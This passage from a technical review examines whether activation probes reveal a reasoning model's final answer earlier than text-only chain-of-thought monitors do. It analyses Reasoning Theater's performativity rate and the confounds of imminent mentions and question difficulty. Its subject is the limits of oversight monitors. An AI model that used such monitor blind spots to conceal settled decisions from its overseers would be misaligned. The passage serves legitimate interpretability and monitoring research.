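Most of these methods predict a single answer, either the one the model gave or the correct one. Zur and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Aware of the Road Not Taken?*, instead used a model's hidden states to predict the distribution of outcomes it might reach. A probe trained to predict this distribution estimates $R_t$ directly. Boppana and colleagues cite the paper by Zur and colleagues as evidence that uncertainty can be decoded during reasoning.

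In principle, a probe trained on single answers should learn the same distribution. Its training minimises the average of $-\log D_t(a)$ over the answers that the model actually gave. For a given prefix, the expected value is

$$-\sum_a R_t(a) \log D_t(a) = H(R_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(R_t \,\|\, D_t)$$

where the entropy $H(R_t) = -\sum_a R_t(a)\log R_t(a)$ measures how open the outcome is. The probe cannot change the entropy, so the best it can do is to make $D_t$ equal to $R_t$, which brings the second term to zero.

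A finished chain may supply hundreds of prefixes for training, but they all carry the same label because they record only one outcome. If the true answer distribution at a prefix is 70% B and 30% C, a single run labels it entirely B or entirely C, and the probe has to infer the 70% from other, similar prefixes. Sampling twenty continuations from that prefix would give the probe a direct estimate, but generating them takes more compute.

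The target also affects how a researcher should score the probe. In this example, a probe that gives B 70% and one that gives it 90% have the same accuracy, because both choose B. But the first has a lower average loss (0.61 versus 0.76, using natural logarithms), because it correctly gives a 30% chance that a continuation would end in another answer. Researchers testing whether an answer is settled should therefore compare the probe's probabilities with resampled outcomes.

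## What a reader of the text alone can predict

Even when a probe predicts the final answer before the text states it, the activations can't contain information about the answer that the text so far lacks. The answer can only be easier to extract from the activations, and how much easier depends on which reader of the text we compare the probe with.

### Why the activations contain no extra information

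Let $X$ be the prefix, $H$ the activations and $A$ the final answer. With fixed weights, $H$ is a function of $X$. The random draws made while sampling do not change this, since the prefix already contains the token that each draw produced. We can therefore write the earlier point, that the activations add no information for someone with the prefix and the weights, as

$$I(A; H \mid X) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(A; H) \le I(A; X)$$

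Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another for a reader with unlimited computing power. The inequality holds because no computation on $X$ can add information about $A$ (the data processing inequality).

Anyone with the model's weights can therefore use a probe to predict the answer from the text alone. They run a second copy of the model on the prefix and apply the probe to the copy's activations. The predictions are exactly as accurate as those of the original probe.

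The argument requires $X$ to include everything the model has read. A study that hides part of the prefix from the text-only reader can give the probe information that the reader lacks. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues warn about tasks that hide the beginning of a chain of thought in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The activations of later tokens contain a good deal of information about the hidden text, which is available to a probe but not to a monitor that reads only the later text.

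### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them.

The paper therefore measures information relative to a set of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, that the reader is able to use. The set might contain all linear classifiers, for example. For a predictor $g$ in $\mathcal{V}$, let $g_X(A)$ be the probability it gives to the final answer after reading $X$, and $g_\varnothing(A)$ the probability it gives with no input. The two quantities

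$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 g_\varnothing(A)\bigr], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid X) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 g_X(A)\bigr]$$

are the lowest average losses that the set can achieve without the input and with it. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid X)$$

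If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this equals the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing the data can increase the usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same measure, points out that decrypting a text has this effect. When a language model computes an intermediate result and represents it in its activations, it similarly increases the information that a linear probe can use.

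In an invented example, four answers are equally common, so a predictor with no input has a loss of 2 bits. The best linear classifier on word counts has a loss of 1.6 bits, and the best linear probe on the activations has a loss of 0.7 bits. The usable information is therefore 0.4 bits for the word counts and 1.3 bits for the activations. The 0.9-bit difference comes from computation the model did while reading the same words. Resampling continuations from these prefixes gives an upper limit. If the final answers they reach have an average entropy of 0.5 bits, no predictor can extract more than 1.5 bits.

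A pointwise version applies to a single prefix $x$ that led to answer $a$:

$$\text{PVI}(x \to a) = \log_2 g_x(a) - \log_2 g_\varnothing(a)$$

where each term uses the best predictor for its case. Raising the probability of the eventual answer from 25% to 50% gives 1 bit. The value is negative when the prefix misleads the reader, which could happen if a chain spends several paragraphs defending option C and then ends in B.

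When a study compares a probe with a reader of the text, both the input and the set $\mathcal{V}$ usually change. A difference in accuracy could come from either change, or from how much training the probe and the reader each received.

### The monitor in *Reasoning Theater*

Boppana and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash as a text-only monitor. They gave it the question, the four options and each prefix of a chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS, and asked which answer the reasoning model would most likely choose if it continued to the end. They told the monitor not to solve the question, to treat discussion of the options as neutral, and to look for phrases that show a leaning, such as "so this seems correct". It had to reply "N/A" if it saw no leaning, and they instructed it to be cautious rather than guess too early.

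On MMLU, the monitor caught up with the probe and the forced answers only later in the chain. On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy rose alongside theirs. To summarise the pattern in one number, the team smoothed the accuracy curves with a quadratic fit and computed their slopes in steps of 5% of the chain. The performativity rate is the average of

$$|\Delta\text{Probe} - \Delta\text{Monitor}|$$

over the steps. The same calculation with forced answers in place of the probe gives a second version.

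| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near 0 means that further reasoning improved both accuracies about equally, which the team interprets as genuine reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate differs enormously between the easier MMLU questions and the harder GPQA Diamond questions. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU. GPT-OSS also writes fewer steps per chain, which makes its curves noisier.

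The rate measures how quickly the gap between the curves changes, not how large it is. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be 0. So the rate of 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond does not show that the monitor could predict the model's answers as well as the probe could, and the paper describes the probe and the forced answers as somewhat ahead there. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the change, so the rate rises equally whether the probe improves faster than the monitor or the monitor catches up.

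Boppana and colleagues explain the monitor's delay with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be relevant, truthful, brief and clear. Training mainly rewards a reasoning model for correct final answers. Being relevant and truthful usually helps with that, but being brief and clear does not. A chain can therefore be relevant and mostly true without ever stating a conclusion that the model could already give.

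### Whether the comparison is fair

The probe and the monitor have different inputs, and only the probe was trained on or given labelled examples, so it could have learned any habits the model has in choosing options.

The monitor could also abstain, while the probe always had to assign probabilities to the four options. Suppose a monitor replies "N/A" for 80% of early prefixes and is right whenever it names an option. Its accuracy is 20% if each "N/A" counts as an error, and 40% if each counts as a one-in-four guess.

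The ban on solving the question probably matters most. The probe has no such restriction, and its input contains the results of the model's own attempt to answer. As in the ferry example, the ban alone can create a gap.

Under these rules, the monitor measures whether the text has disclosed a leaning, while the probe measures whether the answer is predictable. Disclosure is worth measuring because someone who skims a chain of thought for its conclusion reads it much as the monitor does. But the gap between the two measurements doesn't show that someone reading only the text couldn't have predicted the answer.

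### What the text reveals without stating an answer

A monitor that looks for phrases of commitment will miss evidence spread through the rest of the wording, and there seems to be a lot of it. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a complete chain of thought, then gave the text to a reading model, either the same model or a different one, and asked for the answer. They call the reading model a probe, but it is a language model that sees only text.

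They first removed every sentence that declared an answer, which made up 3–11% of the words. Accuracy showed no statistically detectable change on two of the three question sets, and fell by about half a percentage point on the third, LogiQA. They then cut progressively larger parts from the end of each chain. Accuracy declined almost in a straight line, whereas it would have dropped sharply once the concluding passage was gone if the reading model had depended on one.

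They also scrambled the text. The table shows the reading model's accuracy for one pairing of models on two sets of questions.

| Text given to the reading model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Chain with all words in random order | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Chain in shuffled blocks of three words | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Chain with sentences in random order | 83.5% | 70.8% |
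| Original chain | 84.2% | 72.3% |

The scrambled words alone gave 57% of the benefit of the full chain on MMLU-Pro and 41% on MATH-Hard. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost none, so the benefit did not come from related vocabulary in general. When Wang and Wei replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the reading model chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time, so it was not simply picking the option whose words stood out.

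Ballon and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from scrambled reasoning. They shuffled tokens, which breaks up longer words, and made the model answer in a single token. Either difference could explain part of the discrepancy.

Wang and Wei scored the reading model against the correct answer rather than the first model's final answer, and the reading model could do some of the solving itself. Their results therefore do not show how early a reader can predict the first model's final answer from its text. They do show that a reader can get most of a chain's benefit without seeing any statement of the answer, which is what Boppana and colleagues' monitor had to look for.

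### Fairer text-only readers

Several kinds of text-only reader would make a better comparison with a probe. Each one allows for a different explanation of the probe's success.

| Text-only reader | If the probe does clearly better, its success does not come only from |
|---|---|
| A reader of the question alone | what the question already makes predictable |
| A classifier trained on word frequencies | telltale words in the prefix |
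| A classifier trained on text embeddings, with the same labels and data splits | the prefix's general meaning, or from having had labelled examples |
| A text model fine-tuned on the labels | features of the text that a fixed embedding omits |
| A probe on another model's activations | what any capable language model would compute from the same text |
| A strong model asked to predict this model's answer | what careful reasoning about the text would reveal |

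The comparison only supports these conclusions if the text-only reader was itself well trained or well prompted. A weak reader rules out very little.

### The question alone

On exam questions, a reader can often predict a model's answer by answering the question. Suppose the reader is right 90% of the time and the model 93% of the time. They agree on at least 83% of the questions, even if they never miss the same one. With accuracies of 60% and 70%, that minimum falls to 30%. A reader that saw none of the reasoning would therefore predict the model's answers well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, much as the probe does on MMLU and GPQA Diamond respectively.

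This is consistent with the finding that answers to easy questions are settled early. If the question alone predicts the final answer that well, the reasoning rarely changes it. But a probe that predicts no better than a reader who sees only the question gives no information specific to this model or run.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compares linear probes with a classifier given only the input text. Both predict whether Qwen3-8B, after reading part of a conversation between several people, decides to speak or stay silent. The classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that most texts contain. The paper measures both with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "speak" case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen "silent" one, where chance is 0.5.

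Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664 and the word-frequency classifier 0.631. The standard deviations were 0.034 and 0.053, so the difference is negligible. The probe stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and reached 0.976 only at the end. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model forms its decision late in the reasoning.

The first comparison is well matched because both methods had access to the same text. The last comparison is uneven because the activations by then also reflect the whole chain of thought, which the word-frequency classifier was not given. If the final sentences say that someone should correct the speaker, a classifier trained on the reasoning might also score close to 1. The jump shows that the decision became easy to read from the activations, but not that it was easier to read from them than from the words.

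The result from before the reasoning began also depends on the kind of input. It comes from a test on 196 short, reconstructed conversations. On full conversations, the probe did modestly better than the text classifier even at that point.

The inputs do match in a second version of the model, which was fine-tuned to decide without reasoning. At the end of the prompt, the probe reached 0.997 and the text classifier 0.621. However, the next token this model writes is its decision. The model's output layer is a linear function of the final layer's activations, so we should expect a linear probe near that point to succeed. The comparison therefore shows how much better a probe can predict the decision than word counts can when the model is about to write it.

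### Word frequencies

A word-frequency classifier that reads the chain of thought is a harder baseline to beat than one that reads only the question. Ivanova and colleagues included one with their nine tasks for testing methods of analysing chains of thought. Most of the tasks are to predict what a model will do next, detect whether someone has intervened in its reasoning, or estimate a property of its possible continuations, such as how much its forced answers vary.

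The team compared TF-IDF and three kinds of activation probe with GPT-5.2, which read the chains as a monitor. Versions of the monitor differed in whether they received a few labelled examples or none, and in whether they gave a yes-or-no label or a score from 0 to 100. The main measure multiplies the shares of positive and negative cases that a method classifies correctly, so random guessing gives 0.25. The tests used data that differed from the training data, because a method that works only on familiar data may have learned accidental features of it.

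Methods trained on each task beat the best monitor on six of the nine tasks. Across the seven main tasks, TF-IDF and the attention probes both performed significantly better than chance. The team cautions that seven is a small number of tasks, and the monitors matched or beat the trained methods on several of them.

TF-IDF uses only the words, not their order, so where it beats GPT-5.2, the text contains a usable signal that the stronger model misses. The trained methods' lead over the monitors therefore doesn't show that activations are more predictive than text. On these averages, training on the task seems to have mattered more than whether a method used words or activations.

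Given part of a chain of thought from Qwen3-32B, even a strong monitor can fail to predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. This can be hard to judge from the wording. In one chain about ice-cream flavours, the model reached the answer 16 and then checked it 13 times without changing it, repeatedly writing what looked like a conclusion.

The team labelled the test prefixes by resampling. A prefix counted as positive if at least 45 of 50 continuations ended the reasoning between 20 and 60 tokens later, and as negative if at least 45 took more than 200 tokens to end it or never did. The team discarded the rest. They also balanced the two groups by length, since long chains are more likely to be near their end, and chose prefixes that stop just before the model states an answer.

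On unfamiliar data, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.90, while the monitors scored below chance on the main measure. Both versions of the monitor that gave scores predicted "stop" for 93% of these prefixes, when the true share was 50%. A monitor with that bias would label 86% of the negative cases "stop" even if it classified every positive case correctly, so its score could not exceed 0.14. On familiar data, these monitors had an AUROC of 0.60–0.62, so they had some ability to rank the prefixes even though their threshold was badly placed. Ivanova and colleagues tried only GPT-5.2 with a few versions of the prompt, and they do not claim that no monitor could do the task.

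### Text embeddings with the same labels and splits

An embedding model turns a passage into a single vector that represents its meaning. A researcher can then fit the same kind of classifier to the embeddings as to the activations, which removes most of the differences in how the two classifiers are trained.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for stories. Four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories. Another model marked the main events and labelled each one by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, the team used activation probes and text predictors to predict the labels of later events. Both used the same prefixes, the same training and test stories, and the same regularised logistic regression.

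One text predictor used an embedding of the whole prefix, and the other averaged embeddings of its parts. Each embedding had 3,072 numbers, the most the embedding model offers, to bring its size closer to that of the activations. The score is average precision, which is higher when a predictor ranks positive cases above negative ones. A predictor that gives every case the same probability gets a score equal to the share of positive cases. The table shows the results for the next event.

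| Model | Probe's score | Probe's gain over a constant prediction | Probe's lead over the better text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

The probes significantly outperformed both text predictors for all four models. But subtracting the last column from the one before it shows that the text predictors achieved 57–81% of the probes' gain over a constant prediction. Comparing the probes only with a constant prediction would have made the whole gain appear to come from the activations.

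The probes predicted event types better than a constant guess for at least four events, but from the second event on they were never significantly better than both text predictors. With 100 test stories per model, a small advantage could have gone undetected. Still, it seems that most of what the probes could predict about later events can be predicted just as well from the text, perhaps because a story's situation makes some developments more likely than others.

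The probe's remaining lead in predicting the next event may partly reflect the choice of embedding. For three of the four models, an embedding of only the last three sentences did better than either of the main text predictors, though still worse than the probe. A single vector for a long story probably dilutes its most recent lines. Jung and colleagues state that stronger text predictors remain to be tested. Their results are for events in stories written without a separate reasoning stage, so the lead may not be the same size for final answers.

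### Fine-tuned text models and other models' activations

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compared a wider range of readers. The readers had to predict whether a step in a mathematical solution is important, meaning that the model can no longer reach the correct answer if the step is removed. They studied five reasoning models and kept only problems that a model solved with reasoning but usually failed without it.

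The probe was a small neural network that received a step's activations from all layers, averaged over the step's tokens. Activations never depend on later tokens, so the probe had to classify each step without information from any later text that used it. The text classifiers had the same architecture, so any difference in performance came from the representation. The test sets contained equal numbers of important and removable steps, so chance accuracy was 50%.

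- Probes on the activations reached at least 80% accuracy.
- Accuracy fell by 10–20% when the model processed each step without the question and the earlier reasoning.
- TF-IDF, sentence embeddings and a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a smaller model that represents text without generating it, scored in between. ModernBERT did better with the earlier reasoning than without it.
- Gemini-2.5-Pro, which read the text and judged each step without any training examples, reached no more than 60% even with the full context.

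The paper concludes that activations contain more information than tokens for this task. Given the argument above, this can only mean usable information, and another of the team's experiments narrows the claim further. The team ran one model's chains through a different model and trained a probe on the second model's activations to predict the first model's labels. For every pair of models, these probes were as accurate as probes trained on the first model's own activations.

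The second model saw only the text, so it and its probe together form a text-only reader, and they matched the original probe. The advantage over ModernBERT and the embeddings therefore came from having a capable language model process the whole text, followed by a trained classifier, and did not require access to the run that produced the chain. The team derived the labels from each model's own gradients, which could have given an unfair advantage to probes on the same model. If it had, the other models' activations should have done worse, and they did not.

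Probes on the activations of a model with random weights were less accurate than probes on trained models but still better than chance. Such a model has learned nothing, so the accuracy above chance must come from features of the text that random processing preserves.

The same swap would be a strong test for an answer probe. If a probe on a second model's activations predicts the first model's final answer equally well, the text and general competence are enough to make the prediction. If a probe on the first model's own activations does better, particularly on questions that model goes on to answer wrongly, those activations give the probe access to information specific to that model.

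### Asking a strong model for a prediction

Strong language models were often among the worst text-only readers in the studies above. Gemini-2.5-Pro rated the importance of steps less accurately than a word-frequency classifier, and GPT-5.2 predicted that nearly every chain would end soon. In principle, strong language models should be the most capable text-only readers, because they can combine clues in the text with their own attempt at the question and what they have learned about other models.

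Both models may have had the relevant information but been unable to apply it to the task. How much a step matters depends on what a particular model can do without it, and a reader has little basis for judging that without examples. Ivanova and colleagues' monitor worked best when it received labelled examples, gave a score instead of a label, and had its threshold tuned.

A fair version of the monitor in *Reasoning Theater* would receive examples of DeepSeek-R1's earlier chains with their final answers, be allowed to solve the question itself, and give a probability for every option. The researcher could then compare the monitor's average loss with the probe's, which would put both on the same scale of usable information.

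The researcher should also report results separately for questions the first model gets wrong, because a reader cannot predict those answers by solving the question correctly. Ballon and colleagues came close to this by having a second model read partial chains that had led the first to a wrong forced answer. Asking the second model the same questions without the partial chains would show how many of the shared errors it would have made anyway.

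## What else an answer probe may be reading

A probe can beat every text-only reader without reading a settled answer, because it learns to use whatever in the activations predicts its labels. It may be detecting which option name the model is about to write, whether the question is so easy that success is predictable, or how much of the chain is left.

### The candidate about to be written

When a model compares several options in its chain of thought, it names them one after another. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. If the name is also the final answer, a probe that has only learned to predict the next few words will seem to have detected a decision.

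Han and colleagues separated these possibilities by training the same kind of probe twice at the same token, once to predict the imminent mention, $M$ (the candidate the model will name next), and once to predict the final answer, $F$. In their main test, the token comes just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and the model has not yet named the correct one. They kept only runs that ended in the correct answer, so $M$ and $F$ always differ.

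Their synthetic task, DecisionDepth, consists of short puzzles about rules, code names and ranges of values. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature points to the answer. The probe gives candidate $k$ the score

$$s_k = (Ux)^\top (V a_k)$$

where $x$ is the rescaled activation vector, $a_k$ is the model's own vector for the candidate, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each of them to four numbers. For Qwen3.5-4B this makes 20,480 trained weights, few enough to limit what the probe could work out by itself.

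With $K$ candidates, a random guess finds the final answer with probability $1/K$. The imminent mention is never the correct answer here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct answer would already be right with probability $1/(K-1)$. The team's measure, the emission gap, subtracts the appropriate chance level from each accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Bigl[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\bigr]\Bigr] - \Bigl[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tfrac{1}{K}\bigr]\Bigr]$$

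For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, this is $(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186)$, or about 0.70. The table shows chance levels in brackets. All figures are medians over three training runs, so the gaps do not follow exactly from the accuracies.

| Model and task | Imminent mention | Final answer | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
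| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

Logical Deduction is a public set of ordering puzzles. Only 61 of its chains had a suitable token, fewer than the team's minimum of 150, so the last row also includes tokens after the model has named the correct answer. On DecisionDepth, the result for Qwen3.5-4B was much the same at layers 20, 24, 28 and 32. At layer 16, the probe could read neither target.

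The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Probe accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after it. Writing down a settled answer would not unsettle it, so the fall suggests that the probe was reading the upcoming word. Accuracy could also fall because the probe reads only one token and the model stores the answer at an earlier one.

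Llama-3.1-8B had probably not worked out the final answer by the tokens the team chose, which would explain the near-chance results for that answer. It scored only 17.8% on DecisionDepth when it answered without reasoning, about what guessing would give. Resampling could still show that the outcome was predictable. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles, so most continuations from these prefixes would presumably reach the correct answer, as in the Parity task. The study therefore shows how well a probe can read an imminent mention when there may be no settled answer to read, but it does not show that an imminent mention hides a settled answer.

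### A setting where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues found the opposite order for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. They used an attention probe that reads the whole prefix, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They tested it at every point in the model's reasoning where the next option letter appeared within 64 tokens and differed from the final answer. They kept both wrong and correct answers.

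At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the imminent mention beat it by 23.0. The difference, averaged over 467 questions, was 39.8 points (97.5% confidence interval 33.6 to 45.9). At layer 31 the difference was 40.3 points.

The comparison favours the final answer, which stays the same throughout a chain while the next letter keeps changing. Even a predictor that knew the best single letter for each question would get the imminent mention right only 57.7% of the time. But other checks suggest that the probe was reading more than recent or upcoming letters:

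- Before the model had written any option letter, the probe already beat the constant guess by 40.2 points.
- Copying the most recent letter beat the constant guess by only 17.5 points.
- On the 102 questions that the model answered wrongly, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

This was the team's third attempt at such a test. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a control with shuffled labels failed. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method for finding the next mention failed because the model went through the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter. An earlier experiment on the DeepSeek model, with a probe that read only the last 64 tokens, had favoured the imminent mention by 79.4% to 30.3%. But a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 42.6%, above the 33.3% expected by chance, probably because models tend to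 discuss the options in order, so the team does not count that experiment as support.

The DecisionDepth and MMLU experiments differ in model, task, reader and choice of tokens, so either result could depend on any of these. To find out which mattered, the team planned to test two models on both tasks with the same method. The probes for the imminent mention did not train properly on DecisionDepth, so that half of the comparison has no results. On MMLU, the results for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 35.6 points at layer 19, although the team wrote the rules for that analysis after a training check had failed. Earlier results for the same model on DecisionDepth had favoured the imminent mention, so the reversal probably doesn't come from the choice of model alone.

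Boppana and colleagues' early decoding on MMLU could be a real signal of the final answer. To check this in a new setting, a researcher would train a second probe to predict the answer the model is about to mention, then test both probes at tokens where that answer differs from the final one.

### Swapping the activations before a mention

Han and colleagues also tried to change what Qwen3.5-4B would write on DecisionDepth. They first pushed the layer-20 activations in the direction that raised the probe's score for another candidate. To check the method, they applied the push where the model gives its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They drew no conclusion from this experiment.

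Then, at a point where the model was about to name candidate B, they replaced the whole layer-20 activation vector with the one from a point in the same chain where the model was about to name candidate C.

| Inserted vector | The model names C next |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| From just before a mention of C | 70.0% |
| From a random point in the chain | 8.6% |
| From just before another mention of B | 0.6% |
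| Random noise of the same size | 0.3% |

The inserted vector usually determined which candidate the model named next. This is roughly what we should expect, because the full vector at that token has to contain the information the later layers use to produce the name. The experiment does not show that the model relied on the particular pattern the probe had learned.

The final answer changed in 0.5% of the runs with a swap and 0.3% of the runs without one, so the model could name a different candidate and still reach the same final answer. But the team had classed the swap as exploratory and had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect. The result could also mean either that the swapped vector contains nothing about the final answer, or that the model works the answer out again from the question and the rest of its reasoning, which the swap left in place.

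### Recognising easy questions

Correctness probes predict whether the final answer will be right, without predicting what it will be. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, a linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning, where 0.5 is chance. The paper interprets this as an internal self-assessment that comes before the written reasoning.

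A probe could score almost as well by recognising easy questions. The study used 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. About 73% of its correct answers were therefore to easy problems, and 82% of its wrong answers were to hard ones. For a predictor that says only "easy" or "hard", the AUROC is the average of these two shares:

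$$\frac{0.73 + 0.82}{2} \approx 0.77$$

Balancing the sample gives it equal numbers of easy and hard problems, but difficulty can still predict success. The study also reports separate probe scores of 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. Each group still combines two of the benchmark's difficulty levels, so scoring them separately only partly removes the effect of difficulty.

Bulut gives an identity that shows what such studies can establish. An AUROC compares pairs of runs in which one is correct and the other wrong. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of these pairs in which both runs answer the same question. Then

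$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A predictor that uses only the question gives both runs of a within-question pair the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. *Temporal Predictors* has one run per question, which makes $\lambda$ zero. Its reported result depends only on comparisons between different questions, so it cannot show whether the probe's output reflects how a particular run is going.

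To test how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers by how often the model had solved the same problem in its other attempts. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The score used neither the text of the question nor the reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.873.

Bulut then rebuilt the four-token probe using 128 problems with 256 runs each from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Across problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.849, close to the original result. Within the 22 problems that had enough correct and wrong runs, it reached 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The score across problems had fallen to 0.586 by the sixteenth token, which suggests that the signal comes from traces of the question in the activations of the first few tokens.

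The rebuilt probe does not explain everything in the original study, where the AUROC stayed near 0.8 for about a hundred tokens. Bulut used a different model and extracted its activations at lower numerical precision. He also trained a probe specifically to look for a signal within problems and found a small one, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of this signal came from three problems, and in two of them the failed runs were four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

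### What a small text model can predict

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) compares correctness probes with BERT, a small language model trained to predict success from the text. It uses three sets of mathematics problems, with test questions chosen so that half the probed model's answers were correct. The table shows the accuracy of both methods before the probed model had written anything.

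| Model and questions | Probe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese school exercises | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Chinese school exercises | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe was ahead in every case, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. But on the Olympiad problems, BERT could predict success from the question alone with about 69% accuracy, which accounts for most of the probe's gain over chance.

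Afzal and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's calculations that BERT cannot find in the text. The evidence for this is weaker in the middle of the chain. On Mistral's AQuA answers, BERT was more accurate than the probe at five of the nine intermediate cuts. They noticed that when Mistral answered these questions wrongly, it often wrote that the question or the options might contain a mistake, and BERT could learn to recognise such remarks.

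The dates in a question can reveal as much as its difficulty about whether the model will answer correctly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the end of the model's training data. Nearly all the correct answers on such tests are to the older questions, so a correctness probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To control for this, the paper adds questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, and compares its probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as the year, subject, length and keywords.

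### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question keeps the difficulty constant. Kirin (2026) made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. For each question, the model reads several facts and rules, then has to decide whether they make a given statement true, make it false or leave it open. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only runs that had not stated an answer by then.

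On the first set of questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. A simple confidence baseline, using the probabilities the model had given to its own tokens, reached 0.515. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin gave the baseline six facts about each question, including its length, the number of steps in the proof and the correct option. This baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

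Within questions, the probe still outperformed the baseline, giving the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52%. A word-frequency classifier using the same 48 tokens scored 75%, so the text contained a signal of similar strength.

Much of this signal seems to concern timing. Across all 237 pairs, Kirin found that the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong run reached its answer earlier than the correct run did, and in 52% of the others. The probe may be detecting early signs that a run will reach its answer quickly, and quick answers are more often wrong. Failed runs in Bulut's data were also unusually short. The probe's results within questions were compatible with chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a second version of the model.

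Kirin also trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 runs that ended in a wrong answer, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17.4%. The probe may have learned to identify the correct option instead of the model's choice. It may also have correctly predicted where most continuations from each prefix would end. The model got 88% of its readable answers right, so most continuations might have ended in the correct option even though the original run did not. Resampling would distinguish the two explanations, as in the ferry example.

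### What counts as a wrong answer

The labels can give a correctness probe another shortcut. Kirin's first test on GSM8K limited answers to 224 tokens. When he reran it on 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct under that limit. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that his software could read were correct. Under the shorter limit, a probe could score well by predicting which answers would be long.

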